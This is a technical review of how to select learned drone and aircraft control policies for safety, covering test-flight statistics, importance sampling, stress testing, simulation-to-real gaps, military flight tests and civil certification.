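Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined the same problem in comparisons between learned policies and classical controllers. Their classical example was the geometric controller, which uses eight adjustable gains to calculate a quadrotor's thrust and turning forces from its position and attitude errors. Engineers can analyse its behaviour mathematically, which makes it attractive as a safe alternative to a neural network. Earlier studies had reported that learned policies were much more accurate.

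Kunapuli and colleagues found that those studies often favoured the learned policy by training it on the same score and kind of flight used in the test, and by showing it the path ahead. The classical controller often had gains set by hand for hovering and no information about the path ahead.

To make the comparison fair, they tuned the eight gains automatically on the same reward and the same looping paths that PPO used for the learned policy. Both controllers also received the next ten points of the path. Each then flew a simulated quadrotor with a fixed arm 1,000 times:

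| Controller | Position error |
|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.117 m |
| Classical, automatically tuned, sees path ahead | 0.136 m |
| Classical, hand-tuned, sees path ahead | 0.167 m |
| Classical, automatically tuned, does not see path ahead | 0.318 m |

The learned policy is 2.7 times as accurate as the classical controller that cannot see the path ahead. Its error is only 14% smaller than that of the best classical controller, which earns slightly more reward. Most of the classical controller's apparent disadvantage therefore came from withholding information from it. On an ordinary quadrotor without the arm, the learned policy kept a small lead in both reward and accuracy.

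Kunapuli and colleagues measured accuracy, not crashes, so their results do not show that the classical controller is safer. But the same check applies to any claim about how much performance is lost by selecting for safety. Marquis and colleagues' 1,000-iteration policy had less than half the mean path error of a conventional controller, but they caution that the result depends on how they tuned both. When Gavra and van Kampen selected for smoothness, tracking became less accurate with a population of 10 but not with a population of 50, so at least part of the lost accuracy came from too small a search.

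How much reward is lost for safety depends partly on how flexible the controller is. Kunapuli and colleagues also tuned classical controllers and trained learned policies for vehicles whose mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20% or up to 40%, then tested them all on the 20% range. The classical controller tuned for the wider range earned 2.7% less reward than the one tuned for the narrower range. For the learned policy, the loss was 0.4%, which could be chance. The classical controller's eight gains have to compromise between light and heavy vehicles, whereas a large network can respond differently to each.

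Even in a fair comparison, the classical controller still did worse than the learned policy in the most demanding task, in which the drone had to catch a thrown ball. With about two seconds to reach the ball, the classical controller caught 97% and the learned policy 99%. With 1.5 seconds, the classical controller caught 49% and the learned policy caught them all. With 0.8 seconds, they caught 30% and 65%, respectively. An operator who never needs the drone to react within these shorter times could use the classical controller and lose almost no performance.

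## How many test flights a safety ranking needs

A policy that never crashes in testing may still have a substantial crash rate. If it crashes in a share p of all flights, and one flight does not affect the next, the chance of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the crash rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

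| Flights without a crash | 95% upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Echevarrieta and colleagues chose checkpoints by their return over five test episodes each. Five episodes provide almost no information about crashes. Tsai and colleagues recorded 40 safe flights under each rule for choosing gains, but that result is still compatible with a crash rate of 7%.

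The same reasoning applies when there are some crashes. In the invented example of four policies with 200 flights each, policy B crashed twice, so its upper limit is about 3.1%. Policy C never crashed, but its upper limit of 1.5% is still above the 1% that the engineer allows. Only policy A's result is clear. It crashed eight times, so its true crash rate is almost certainly above 1%.

The formula assumes that each flight uses newly sampled wind, starting state and commands. If the gusts are the only source of randomness, 200 flights through the same ten gusts count as only ten tests.

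### Telling two policies apart

Suppose two policies fly 200 times each and there are two crashes, both by the same policy. If the policies were equally safe, each crash would be equally likely to come from either, so the chance of both coming from the same policy would be 2 × (½)², or 50%, which is no reason to prefer one policy. If there are eight crashes and one policy has them all, the chance is 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8%, and the engineer can conclude that this policy is less safe. If one policy has eight crashes and the other has two, the result is less clear, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

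Engineers can estimate in advance how many flights they will need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates p₁ and p₂ with an ordinary 5% test, each policy must fly roughly this many times:

n ≈ 7.85 · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Separating 4% from 1% takes about 420 flights per policy. Separating 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700.

Stopping as soon as the answer is clear can save flights, but it requires a test designed for that purpose. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every flight gets many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test that allows early stopping. Both policies fly once, each flight gets a score between 0 and 1, and a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1, changes as follows:

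X ← X · ( 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) )

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies. The program sets ξ, between 0 and 1, from earlier flights only. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer therefore stops testing and declares the new policy better once X reaches 20.

Snyder and colleagues used this test to compare reinforcement-learning algorithms by return on simulated tasks. Separating PPO from DDPG, an older relative of TD3, took 8 episodes of each on a running robot, 22 on a two-legged walker and 267 on a pendulum. SAC and TD3 both earned the maximum return on the pendulum, so the test could not separate them even with 1,000 episodes.

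Comparing crash rates takes far more flights. If a safe flight scores 1 and a crash scores 0, each crash by the old policy can at most double X. Reaching 20 takes at least five crashes by the old policy, even if the new one never crashes. At a crash rate of 1%, five crashes take 500 flights on average. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a more efficient test for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the evaluator fixes the error limit and the maximum number of trials beforehand. That test needed an average of 95 trials per policy in Snyder and colleagues' artificial comparisons, while their own test needed about 120. But the success rates in those comparisons differed by at least 10 percentage points, and good flight controllers rarely differ that much in crash rate.

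Scoring each flight on a scale can reduce the number of flights needed. On five simulated manipulation tasks, giving partial credit for completed subtasks cut the total from 1,280 trials to 598. An engineer could record the lowest height or the highest load factor in each flight instead of only whether the aircraft crashed. These scores may not rank policies by crash rate, though, because a policy that usually keeps a wide margin may still crash more often than one that always keeps a narrow margin.

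Comparing many policies takes even more evidence. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, and the usual correction divides the permitted 5% error among them. Snyder and colleagues apply this correction when they compare four policies. With 20 policies, X must reach 3,800 for a pair, which requires the worse policy to crash at least 12 times instead of five.

### Deciding whether a landing controller is good enough

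Approving a policy, unlike ranking it against others, requires only that policy's results. Jiang and Yang count a landing as safe only if it meets all six of their criteria for position, speed, pitch and leg contact. A policy that passes each criterion 99% of the time would therefore land safely only about 94% of the time if the failures are independent.

They then calculate how likely it is that the policy's true rate of safe landings, p, meets the standard of 95%. Before testing, they treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After S safe and F unsafe landings, the probabilities of the different values of p follow a beta distribution:

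p ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The approval probability q is the share of this distribution at or above 0.95. With no unsafe landings in n attempts, it is:

q = 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

Ten safe landings out of ten give a q of 43%, while 200 out of 200 give more than 99.9%. Once a policy has made at least 30 landings, the rule approves it if q is 95% or higher and rejects it if q is 5% or lower. Four unsafe landings in the first 30 are enough to reject a policy. Approval takes 58 landings if all are safe and 92 if one is unsafe.

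Some of the results were:

| Checkpoint | Safe landings | Approval probability q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million steps | 89.8% | 1.2% | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million steps | 94.1% | 24.2% | Undecided |
| PPO, 8 million steps | 87.2% | 0.05% | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 95.7% | 57.3% | Undecided |
| SAC, 1 million steps | 88.0% | 0.2% | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million steps | 99.0% | 96.5% | Approve |

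The PPO checkpoint from 10 million steps has an observed success rate above the 95% standard, but q is only 57% because a policy somewhat below the standard could easily produce the same result. An engineer who compared the observed rate with the standard without calculating q would approve the checkpoint.

Jiang and Yang state that the better SAC checkpoint passed after 74 landings, which does not fit the rule. A policy with no unsafe landings would have passed at 58, and with one unsafe landing among the first 74, q would have been only 89%. The approval is still consistent with the rule, because 99 safe landings out of 100 give the reported q of 96.5%.

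Reward and approval did not always match. Some landings earned a high reward despite breaking a safety limit. Reward also generally rose during PPO training, while the rate of safe landings fell from 94.1% to 87.2% between 7 and 8 million steps. This is limited evidence about ranking. The safest PPO checkpoint was also the last, so choosing by reward may well have picked it too. Jiang and Yang plot the rewards without listing them, so their exact values can't be compared.

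The rule is also more likely to approve at least one bad policy when an engineer applies it to many candidates. A policy that lands safely 94% of the time, just short of the standard, has about a 4% chance of passing. With ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. Jiang and Yang did not simulate how often repeated use of the rule approves bad policies, and they name this as future work.

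### Why the best record is partly luck

Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that each crash in 2% of flights and tests each one 50 times. Each policy has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing its tests without a crash, so about seven of them will show no crashes. If the engineer picks one of those seven and reports a crash rate of zero, its true rate is still 2%, the same as that of the other 19.

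The upper limit of 3/n fails here too, because it applies to a policy chosen before the test. For 50 clean flights, the limit is 5.8%. If all 20 policies crash in 6% of flights, there is a 60% chance that at least one has a clean record, and the engineer would report a limit below the true rate. Dividing the 5% error among the 20 policies corrects this, but it raises the limit to about 6/n, or 11% for 50 flights.

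A better remedy is to freeze the chosen policy and test it again with new winds, starting states and commands. Its earlier luck has no effect on the new flights, so the 3/n limit holds. To show that the crash rate is below 1%, the policy must complete 299 new flights without a crash. A policy with a 2% crash rate would do this only 0.2% of the time.

At 80 seconds per flight, the length of Gavra and van Kampen's test flights, 299 flights take 6.6 hours. That is easy to do in simulation, but each failure could destroy a real aircraft. The test will also reject some good policies. One that crashes in 0.1% of flights has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 299. If one crash is allowed, the test rejects fewer good policies but needs 473 flights.

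If the chosen policy fails, the engineer can test the runner-up, but that takes a new set of flights and creates another chance for a policy to pass by luck. If seven policies each have a crash rate of exactly 1% and the engineer tests them in turn, the chance that one eventually passes is about 30%. The engineer should therefore decide in advance how many candidates to allow and make the test stricter to match.

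### Searching for rare crashes

Random testing of very safe policies is impractical even in simulation. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, takes about 280,000.

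Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often and then correcting for having done so. The estimated crash rate is:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if flight i crashes and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of the flight's conditions xᵢ in normal operation divided by their probability in the test. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of flights and a policy crashes in 20% of those flights and in no others. Its true crash rate is 0.2%, so 1,000 random flights would produce about two crashes. If the engineer adds strong gusts to half the test flights, there will be about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is again 0.2%, but based on 100 crashes instead of two. Without the weights, the engineer would report a crash rate of 10%.

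This requires knowing which conditions are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, identified them using earlier checkpoints of the policy, which fail more often than the finished policy but tend to fail in related ways. They trained a network on those failures to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition, then tested the finished policy mainly where the predicted chance was high.

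One task was to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing. A typical finished policy fell once in 110,000 random episodes. An engineer would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The guided search found one after 33 episodes. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 guided episodes or 510,000 random ones. Guidance saves less in estimation because the test has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

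Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid policy, excluding those from the start of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the checkpoints still had no failures, so an engineer could only have picked one of them at random. The weighted search selected a policy that would run more than three times as long between failures as a random pick from those 36. This is the most direct evidence that better testing can help select safer policies, though it comes from one simulated task.

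The method will also usually underestimate the failure rate if the network wrongly treats some condition as harmless, because the test will rarely include that condition. A common precaution is to draw some of the test conditions from their normal distribution. The gain over plain sampling depends on how rare failures are and how well the network predicts them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimated how often a simulated quadrotor would leave its permitted range of heights, which happened in about 1.37% of flights. From a million samples, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% and plain sampling gave 1.43%, a difference that would hardly affect a choice between policies.

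Adaptive stress testing instead tries to find the most likely way for a system to fail. A second learning program controls the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this program's reward depends on whether a failure occurs and how likely the disturbances were. The program therefore looks for failures under plausible conditions rather than extreme ones, such as a hurricane that no controller could survive.

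Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and gave its developers the most likely near-collisions. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used it on aircraft navigation software and found more failures, and more likely ones, than with the methods they compared it with. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two guided methods, one of them adaptive stress testing, found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none.

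Counting these failures does not give a crash rate, because the count depends on how long the search ran and which conditions it covered. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to converge on one failure and miss others. Comparing each policy's most likely failure also does not show which policy is safer. Suppose policy A can fail in only one way, which happens in 1 in 10,000 flights, and policy B can fail in 1,000 ways, each of which happens in 1 in a million. A has the more likely single failure, but B crashes ten times as often. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate as separate tasks.

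Search is still useful for rejecting candidates and for showing what to fix. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that looks for scenarios where one system fails and another does not, which suits a choice between two policies. An engineer comparing policies A and B should search equally hard for scenarios where only A fails and scenarios where only B fails, because a scenario chosen to defeat A will make A look worse than it is.

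### Ranking checkpoints without flying them

Since test flights are expensive, a method that ranks policies without any would be valuable. *RACE* does this for robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. It shows each checkpoint the sensor readings from a fixed set of successful runs and compares the checkpoint's commands with those that the robot actually carried out. The tolerance η at each moment comes from how much the recorded commands differ in similar situations, so it is tight for precise placement and loose in open space. For a single group of commands, such as those for the gripper's position, the score at each step is:

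w = exp( −max(0, δ/η − 1) )

Here δ is the difference between the checkpoint's command and the recorded one. A difference within tolerance scores 1, and a difference of twice the tolerance scores 0.37. The program keeps a running product of the scores and averages it over the run, so an early mistake lowers the product for the rest of the run.

On eight simulated tasks with 12 checkpoints per training run, the checkpoint with the highest success rate came first in 44% of runs and among the top five in 95%. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for ranking by ordinary prediction error on the training objective. The team also carried out 1,800 runs on a real robot arm, 30 per checkpoint on each task, and found that the score generally agreed with success. (With 30 runs, a measured success rate of 50% can be off by 18 points either way, so the ranking by success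 is itself uncertain.)

Average prediction error can mislead. In one test, the team disturbed a policy either slightly throughout a task or strongly at the critical moments. Prediction error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but success fell by 4 percentage points with the slight disturbance and 40 with the strong one. The *RACE* score fell by 1% and 53%, respectively.

A score like this can at most produce a shortlist for safety selection. Keeping the top five of 12 checkpoints would more than double the number of test flights available for each. But the method measures resemblance to successful runs, and a few calm, successful flights contain no information about how a policy handles a gust. The score also gives little weight to late mistakes, although the last tenth of a run is the most dangerous part for a landing aircraft. A single difference of twice the tolerance lowers the score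 to 0.43 if it comes a tenth of the way through a run, but only to 0.94 if it comes nine-tenths through. *RACE* cautions that its scores are not success rates and that the selected policies still need testing.

### More candidates and an imperfect checker

Fresh flights correct for luck, but not for a mistake the checker makes every time. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied this problem when selecting actions rather than whole policies. Their simulated robot arm follows written instructions using camera images. At each decision, its policy proposes N short sequences of actions, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced errors into the checking simulator only, either shifting the positions of objects by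 around 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

Averaged over 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 had these effects:

| Checker | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| With errors | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |

More candidates helped in both cases, but the errors removed most of the improvement in safety. Khattar and colleagues also tested what is in effect a safety gate, which discarded every action the checker predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining action with the most progress. With errors in the object positions, the number of unsafe actions that passed the gate and were chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Part of this increase may be because the five-candidate count excludes 268 decisions in which no candidate passed the gate.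 But the number of unsafe choices the checker missed also rose under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

The same can happen when an engineer selects whole policies in a simulator. Suppose one trained policy in 100 exploits a flaw in the simulator that makes it look both safe and fast. The chance that such a policy is among the candidates and wins is 10% with ten candidates and 87% with 200. More test flights in that simulator would only confirm the wrong choice, so the final test has to use something without the flaw, such as an independent simulator or the real vehicle.

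Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the faulty checker. Choosing at random among the high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly. It helped less when the object positions were wrong. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress had mixed results. For the position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

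Their study also contains a small example of selection by luck. They highlighted two groups of tasks in which having more candidates had made the robot less safe, and acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results. When they increased the runs per task from 10 to 18, the pattern held in one group and weakened in the other.

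## Whether safety measured in simulation holds on a real aircraft

A simulator can make every policy look safer than it is and still rank the policies correctly. If each policy crashes twice as often on the real aircraft as in simulation, the ranking stays the same, although a limit on simulated crash rates will let dangerous policies through. The ranking changes only when moving to the real aircraft raises some policies' crash rates more than others'. If policy A crashes in 1% of simulated flights and policy B in 2%, A remains the better choice unless its rate rises by over one percentage point more than B's. Researchers rarely check whether the ranking holds, because they usually fly only one policy on the real aircraft.

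### Differences that affect some policies more than others

Delay does the most harm to policies that react quickly. A delay of d seconds shifts the response to an oscillation of f hertz by 360·f·d degrees. Once the shift exceeds 90°, a command that should oppose a rotation starts to reinforce it. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, this happens above about 4.2 Hz. In Tsai and colleagues' simulated tests, this delay made the more aggressive of two networks unsafe but not the other.

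Actuators also have a maximum speed. A control surface that swings 10° either way at 5 Hz has to reach 314° per second. A slower servo lags, which adds delay when the policy is making its largest corrections.

Sensor noise and vibration can reinforce each other. Propellers shake the frame, the gyroscopes register the shaking as rotation, and a policy that reacts strongly to small changes responds with motor commands that can add to the vibration. A simulator that treats the frame as rigid and adds independent random noise leaves out this loop. Wind can also change how policies rank on safety, because a policy that flies close to its limits in smooth air has less margin for a gust that the simulator never generated.

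A neural network's output can be unpredictable when its inputs lie outside the range it saw in training. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) describe an example in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, which involves a small drone that chases other drones. The policy's inputs at first included the time since the start of the chase. In training, this time never exceeded the length of an episode, but on the real aircraft the program ran continuously while the pilot switched the policy's control on and off. The time grew far beyond the training range and the policy behaved unpredictably, a fault that simulated flights of normal length would not have exposed.

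### Why rapid commands look harmless in a simulator

A policy in training may command full thrust at one step and none at the next. Chen, Yu and colleagues note in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) that a simulated quadrotor can often keep flying after such commands, but a real one cannot follow them and may become unstable.

Inertia explains much of this. Suppose a control surface receives a command that oscillates at f hertz, and its servo responds with a lag of τ seconds. If air resistance is ignored, the angle through which the aircraft swings is proportional to:

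1 / ( f² · √(1 + (2πfτ)²) )

With the 0.05-second lag in van Hamersveld and colleagues' model, a 10 Hz command swings the aircraft about 1/300 as much as a 1 Hz command of the same size, so a reward based on tracking error hardly changes. But the control surface travels about three times as far per second at 10 Hz, because it completes ten times as many cycles, each about a third as large.

A real aircraft also damps these movements, so a more accurate flight model would not solve the problem. An engineer has to add the resulting wear, heat and power use to the simulator, or measure the commands directly. Boston University's quadrotor flights showed that the power use alone can be large.

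### Larger deviations on a real octorotor

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, measured how much less safe a policy was on a real eight-rotor drone than in simulation. They trained the policy with PPO to counteract wind. Every half second, the policy adjusts a conventional controller's horizontal velocity command by up to 1 metre per second in each direction.

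They made five real flights, four along an E-shaped path and one along a longer path with more complex turns. They then simulated the same paths with the wind they had estimated from the real drone's drift. Their metrics were the average and maximum distance from the straight line between waypoints, and the share of time spent outside a corridor around that line:

| Flight | Average deviation | Maximum deviation | Time outside 2 m | Time outside 5 m |
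|---|---|---|---|---|
| E shape, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% | 0% |
| E shape, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% | 0% |
| Longer path, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% | 0% |
| Longer path, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% | 0% |

Coursey and colleagues report that deviation increased by around 100%, but the average increased by about 140% according to their figures. They still judge that the flights may have been safe enough, because the drone was within 2 metres of the line on average and never strayed more than 5 metres from it. The average is a poor reason for accepting a 2-metre corridor, since the drone could have hit an obstacle just outside the corridor during up to a fifth of the flight. Staying within 5 metres is a better reason to consider the flights safe, but on the longer path the drone came within about a centimetre of exceeding that distance.

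To find the cause of the extra deviation, Coursey and colleagues compared the distribution of each measurement in simulated and real flights. Heading differed greatly because the simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the drone towards its next waypoint. Neural networks trained on the simulated flights also made their largest errors when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one. This is good evidence of a mismatch, but they did not repeat the flights with a fixed heading, so it may not explain all of the extra deviation. The real drone also used different software for its low-level control.

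### Policies that tied in simulation and differed in flight

Chen and colleagues' study says more about ranking, because they flew many policies on the same real quadrotor, a Crazyflie. They trained policies with PPO to follow a path and identified five factors that helped:

- giving the policy its velocity, and its orientation as a rotation matrix
- giving the critic the elapsed time
- penalising the difference between successive commands
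- measuring the drone's physical properties and randomising only those that are hard to measure
- training on large batches of data from many simulated drones at once

Chen and colleagues tested the first two only in simulation and the other three in real flight too. The result for batch size is the most relevant to selecting a policy. When they increased the batch from 256 to 8,192 simulated drones, the error in simulation stayed about the same, but the error on the real drone fell. An engineer who compared these policies only in the simulator would have had little reason to prefer any of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger batches help because they contain more varied data, but the team did not test this explanation.

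For smoothness, they compared penalties in the reward with two methods that alter the commands directly. The table gives the average position error on a figure-eight path, in metres, at top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 metres per second:

| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes between commands | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Penalty on the size of commands | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
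| Penalty on jerk | 0.024 | 0.047 | Failed |
| Penalty on the rate of change of jerk | 0.026 | Failed | Failed |
| Penalty on acceleration | 0.183 | 0.329 | Failed |
| Clipping large commands | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.310 |
| Low-pass filter | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The policy with a penalty on changes between commands performed best at every speed. The policy with a penalty on jerk came second at slow and normal speeds but failed at the fast speed, so gentle real flights can mislead an engineer much as a simulator can. Halving the penalty weight from its chosen value caused some fast flights to fail, and raising it could make tracking less accurate.

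Randomising the simulated drone's properties had mixed effects. A policy trained with accurately measured properties had an error of 0.028 metres at normal speed. Varying one property by up to 10% during training raised the error to between 0.034 and 0.041 metres, and varying it by up to 30% raised it to between 0.050 and 0.066 metres. But when Chen and colleagues deliberately set the thrust coefficient 30% too high, randomising it reduced the error from 0.107 to 0.035 metres. Randomising did not fix a policy trained with the mass set 30% too high, even though the randomised range included the true mass.

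These flights took place indoors, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and orientation, so they do not test wind or poor position estimates. The study reports tracking errors and failures but not crash rates. Chen and colleagues randomly chose which policy to fly from three seeds instead of taking the best, so selection bias did not inflate their main results.

### The unexplained rudder oscillation

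Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies for their interceptor, a 2.9-kilogram model aeroplane with a camera in its nose, but report on only the one that succeeded in real flight. They stopped developing other policies once this one had intercepted stationary virtual targets. They therefore chose the policy by its real flights, but the study does not show how well the simulator had ranked the candidates. They never flew the two conventional guidance controllers that the policy beat in most simulated conditions.

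In both simulation and flight, the policy swung the rudder back and forth, and the aircraft yawed visibly even with its wings level, so the simulator had predicted the rough control correctly. The reward penalised changes in command, but only weakly for slow swings. By the published formula, moving the rudder through its full range and back once a second would lose less than 0.1% of the maximum reward for closing on the target. A separate penalty on rotation was stronger, at about 9% of that maximum for a yaw rate that peaks at 1 radian per second, which makes the oscillation harder to explain.

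Van Hamersveld and colleagues considered four explanations:

- The swinging might help the policy judge distance by viewing the target from different angles. But a perfect camera cut the position error to nearly zero and left the oscillation unchanged.
- It might sweep the camera around to find a lost target. But the aircraft seemed to find targets again equally well without it.
- It might act as an airbrake. But airspeeds were similar with and without it.
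- It might come from a programming error that had made turning about twice as hard in training. They thought this unlikely, because removing the rudder reduced performance less in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one.

The size of the oscillation rose almost in proportion to the estimated distance to the target, and false estimates changed it in the same way. The distance estimate therefore controls the oscillation, but this does not explain why training produced the oscillation.

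They also replaced the learned rudder control with a conventional controller that reduces sideslip. They report that this did not significantly lower the interception rate, but they give no figure and appear to have tested it only in simulation. They suspect that the oscillation accounted for some of the reward, but did not confirm it. If the interception rate was unaffected, the version with the conventional rudder would be the better choice, but an engineer would need to measure smoothness to see that.

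In real flight, the policy passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts. It came within 3 metres of a moving virtual target in four of eight attempts, missed in two, and steered away in the other two, probably because the estimated distance was outside the range used in training. Van Hamersveld and colleagues count three successes in six attempts against a real aircraft whose pilot took evasive action. The pilots broke off these chases to avoid a collision, at distances estimated from video as about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, though the last two are probably overestimates. The simulator counted only approaches within 3 metres as successes, so these results cannot be compared directly with the simulated success rate.

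Some problems had little to do with how well the policy flew. In one attempt, the camera system locked onto a bird or another aircraft. In earlier flights, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. Correcting the data rate was one of the main steps that made the transfer to the real aircraft work.

### How candidates reach crewed test aircraft

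The US Air Force tests learned policies, which it calls agents, on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams in an earlier programme usually started with software-only simulation, then moved to simulation with real hardware in the loop, and then to live flight. The second stage can reveal faults such as the interceptor's data-rate mismatch.

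In 2025, the Air Force's Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin took a similar approach in the Have Remy project, with agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and tested them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best performers advanced to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators, where student test pilots watched from the cockpit. At least five agents faced simulated missiles in about half a dozen flights that autumn. The crew took back control once an agent evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded safety limits.

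Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and claims robust transfer from simulation. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the transfer had worked. Some missiles were impossible to evade, so they judged the transfer by whether the aircraft behaved as the simulations had led them to expect. These judgements come from people who ran the project, and neither account compares simulated and real behaviour numerically.

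One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Selection criteria for crewed aircraft could reasonably rule out this manoeuvre, though it might be acceptable on an uncrewed aircraft.

The public accounts describe the stages of selection, the approximate number of agents and the use of performance to decide which agents advanced. They omit how the team measured performance, how heavily it weighted safety, what limits applied and how many simulated runs each agent flew. Because only the top agents went forward, the flights can't show whether any rejected agents would have performed better on the real aircraft. Flying a few middle-ranked agents would help to check this.

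The X-62A has also carried a safety filter, which passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). In some of them, a pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. These results are evidence that a filter can work on a real fighter, but a human was flying, so they do not show how the filter would interact with a learned policy. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that agents stayed within real airspace boundaries during 12 tests in December 2022. In August 2026, AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) reported 27 intercepts of a crewed jet by the X-62A.

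VENOM, a joint programme of the Air Force and the research agency DARPA, extends this testing to F-16s from the operational fleet. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (DVIDS, 2026), an Air Force account, describes simulation work dating back to 2024 and months of ground tests. The team checked the modified aircraft in flight in June 2026, and an agent took control in the air in July. The test pilot who remains on board can switch between human and AI control, according to *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026). Neither account states how the team chose the agent. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a public testing handbook by two Air Force officers, predates these flights and so can't report the criteria applied to them.

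A pilot who can take over makes it safer to fly an agent with an uncertain record, but also makes the agent's own crash rate harder to measure, because the pilot may intervene before anyone knows whether the agent would have recovered.

### What civil regulators ask for

For large civil aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA require catastrophic system failures to be extremely improbable, which conventionally means no more than about one per billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by counting simulated crashes alone, because that would take about three billion simulated hours without a crash. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that they specified, built and checked the software with a rigour that matches the possible harm. It does not assign the software a failure rate.

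The FAA's 2024 roadmap on artificial intelligence distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and proposes to start with lower-risk uses. It is a plan for developing approval methods and does not set a test for approving learned controllers.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that the trained model works on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. This guidance predates the agency's draft extension to reinforcement learning.

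Neither the FAA roadmap nor EASA's 2024 guidance specifies a simulated crash rate that would be sufficient for approval. But EASA's ordinary certification procedures list simulation as a way to show compliance, alongside analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests. The developer would have to show that the simulator represents the real aircraft in the conditions that matter. For the octorotor, those conditions would have included the direction it was facing.
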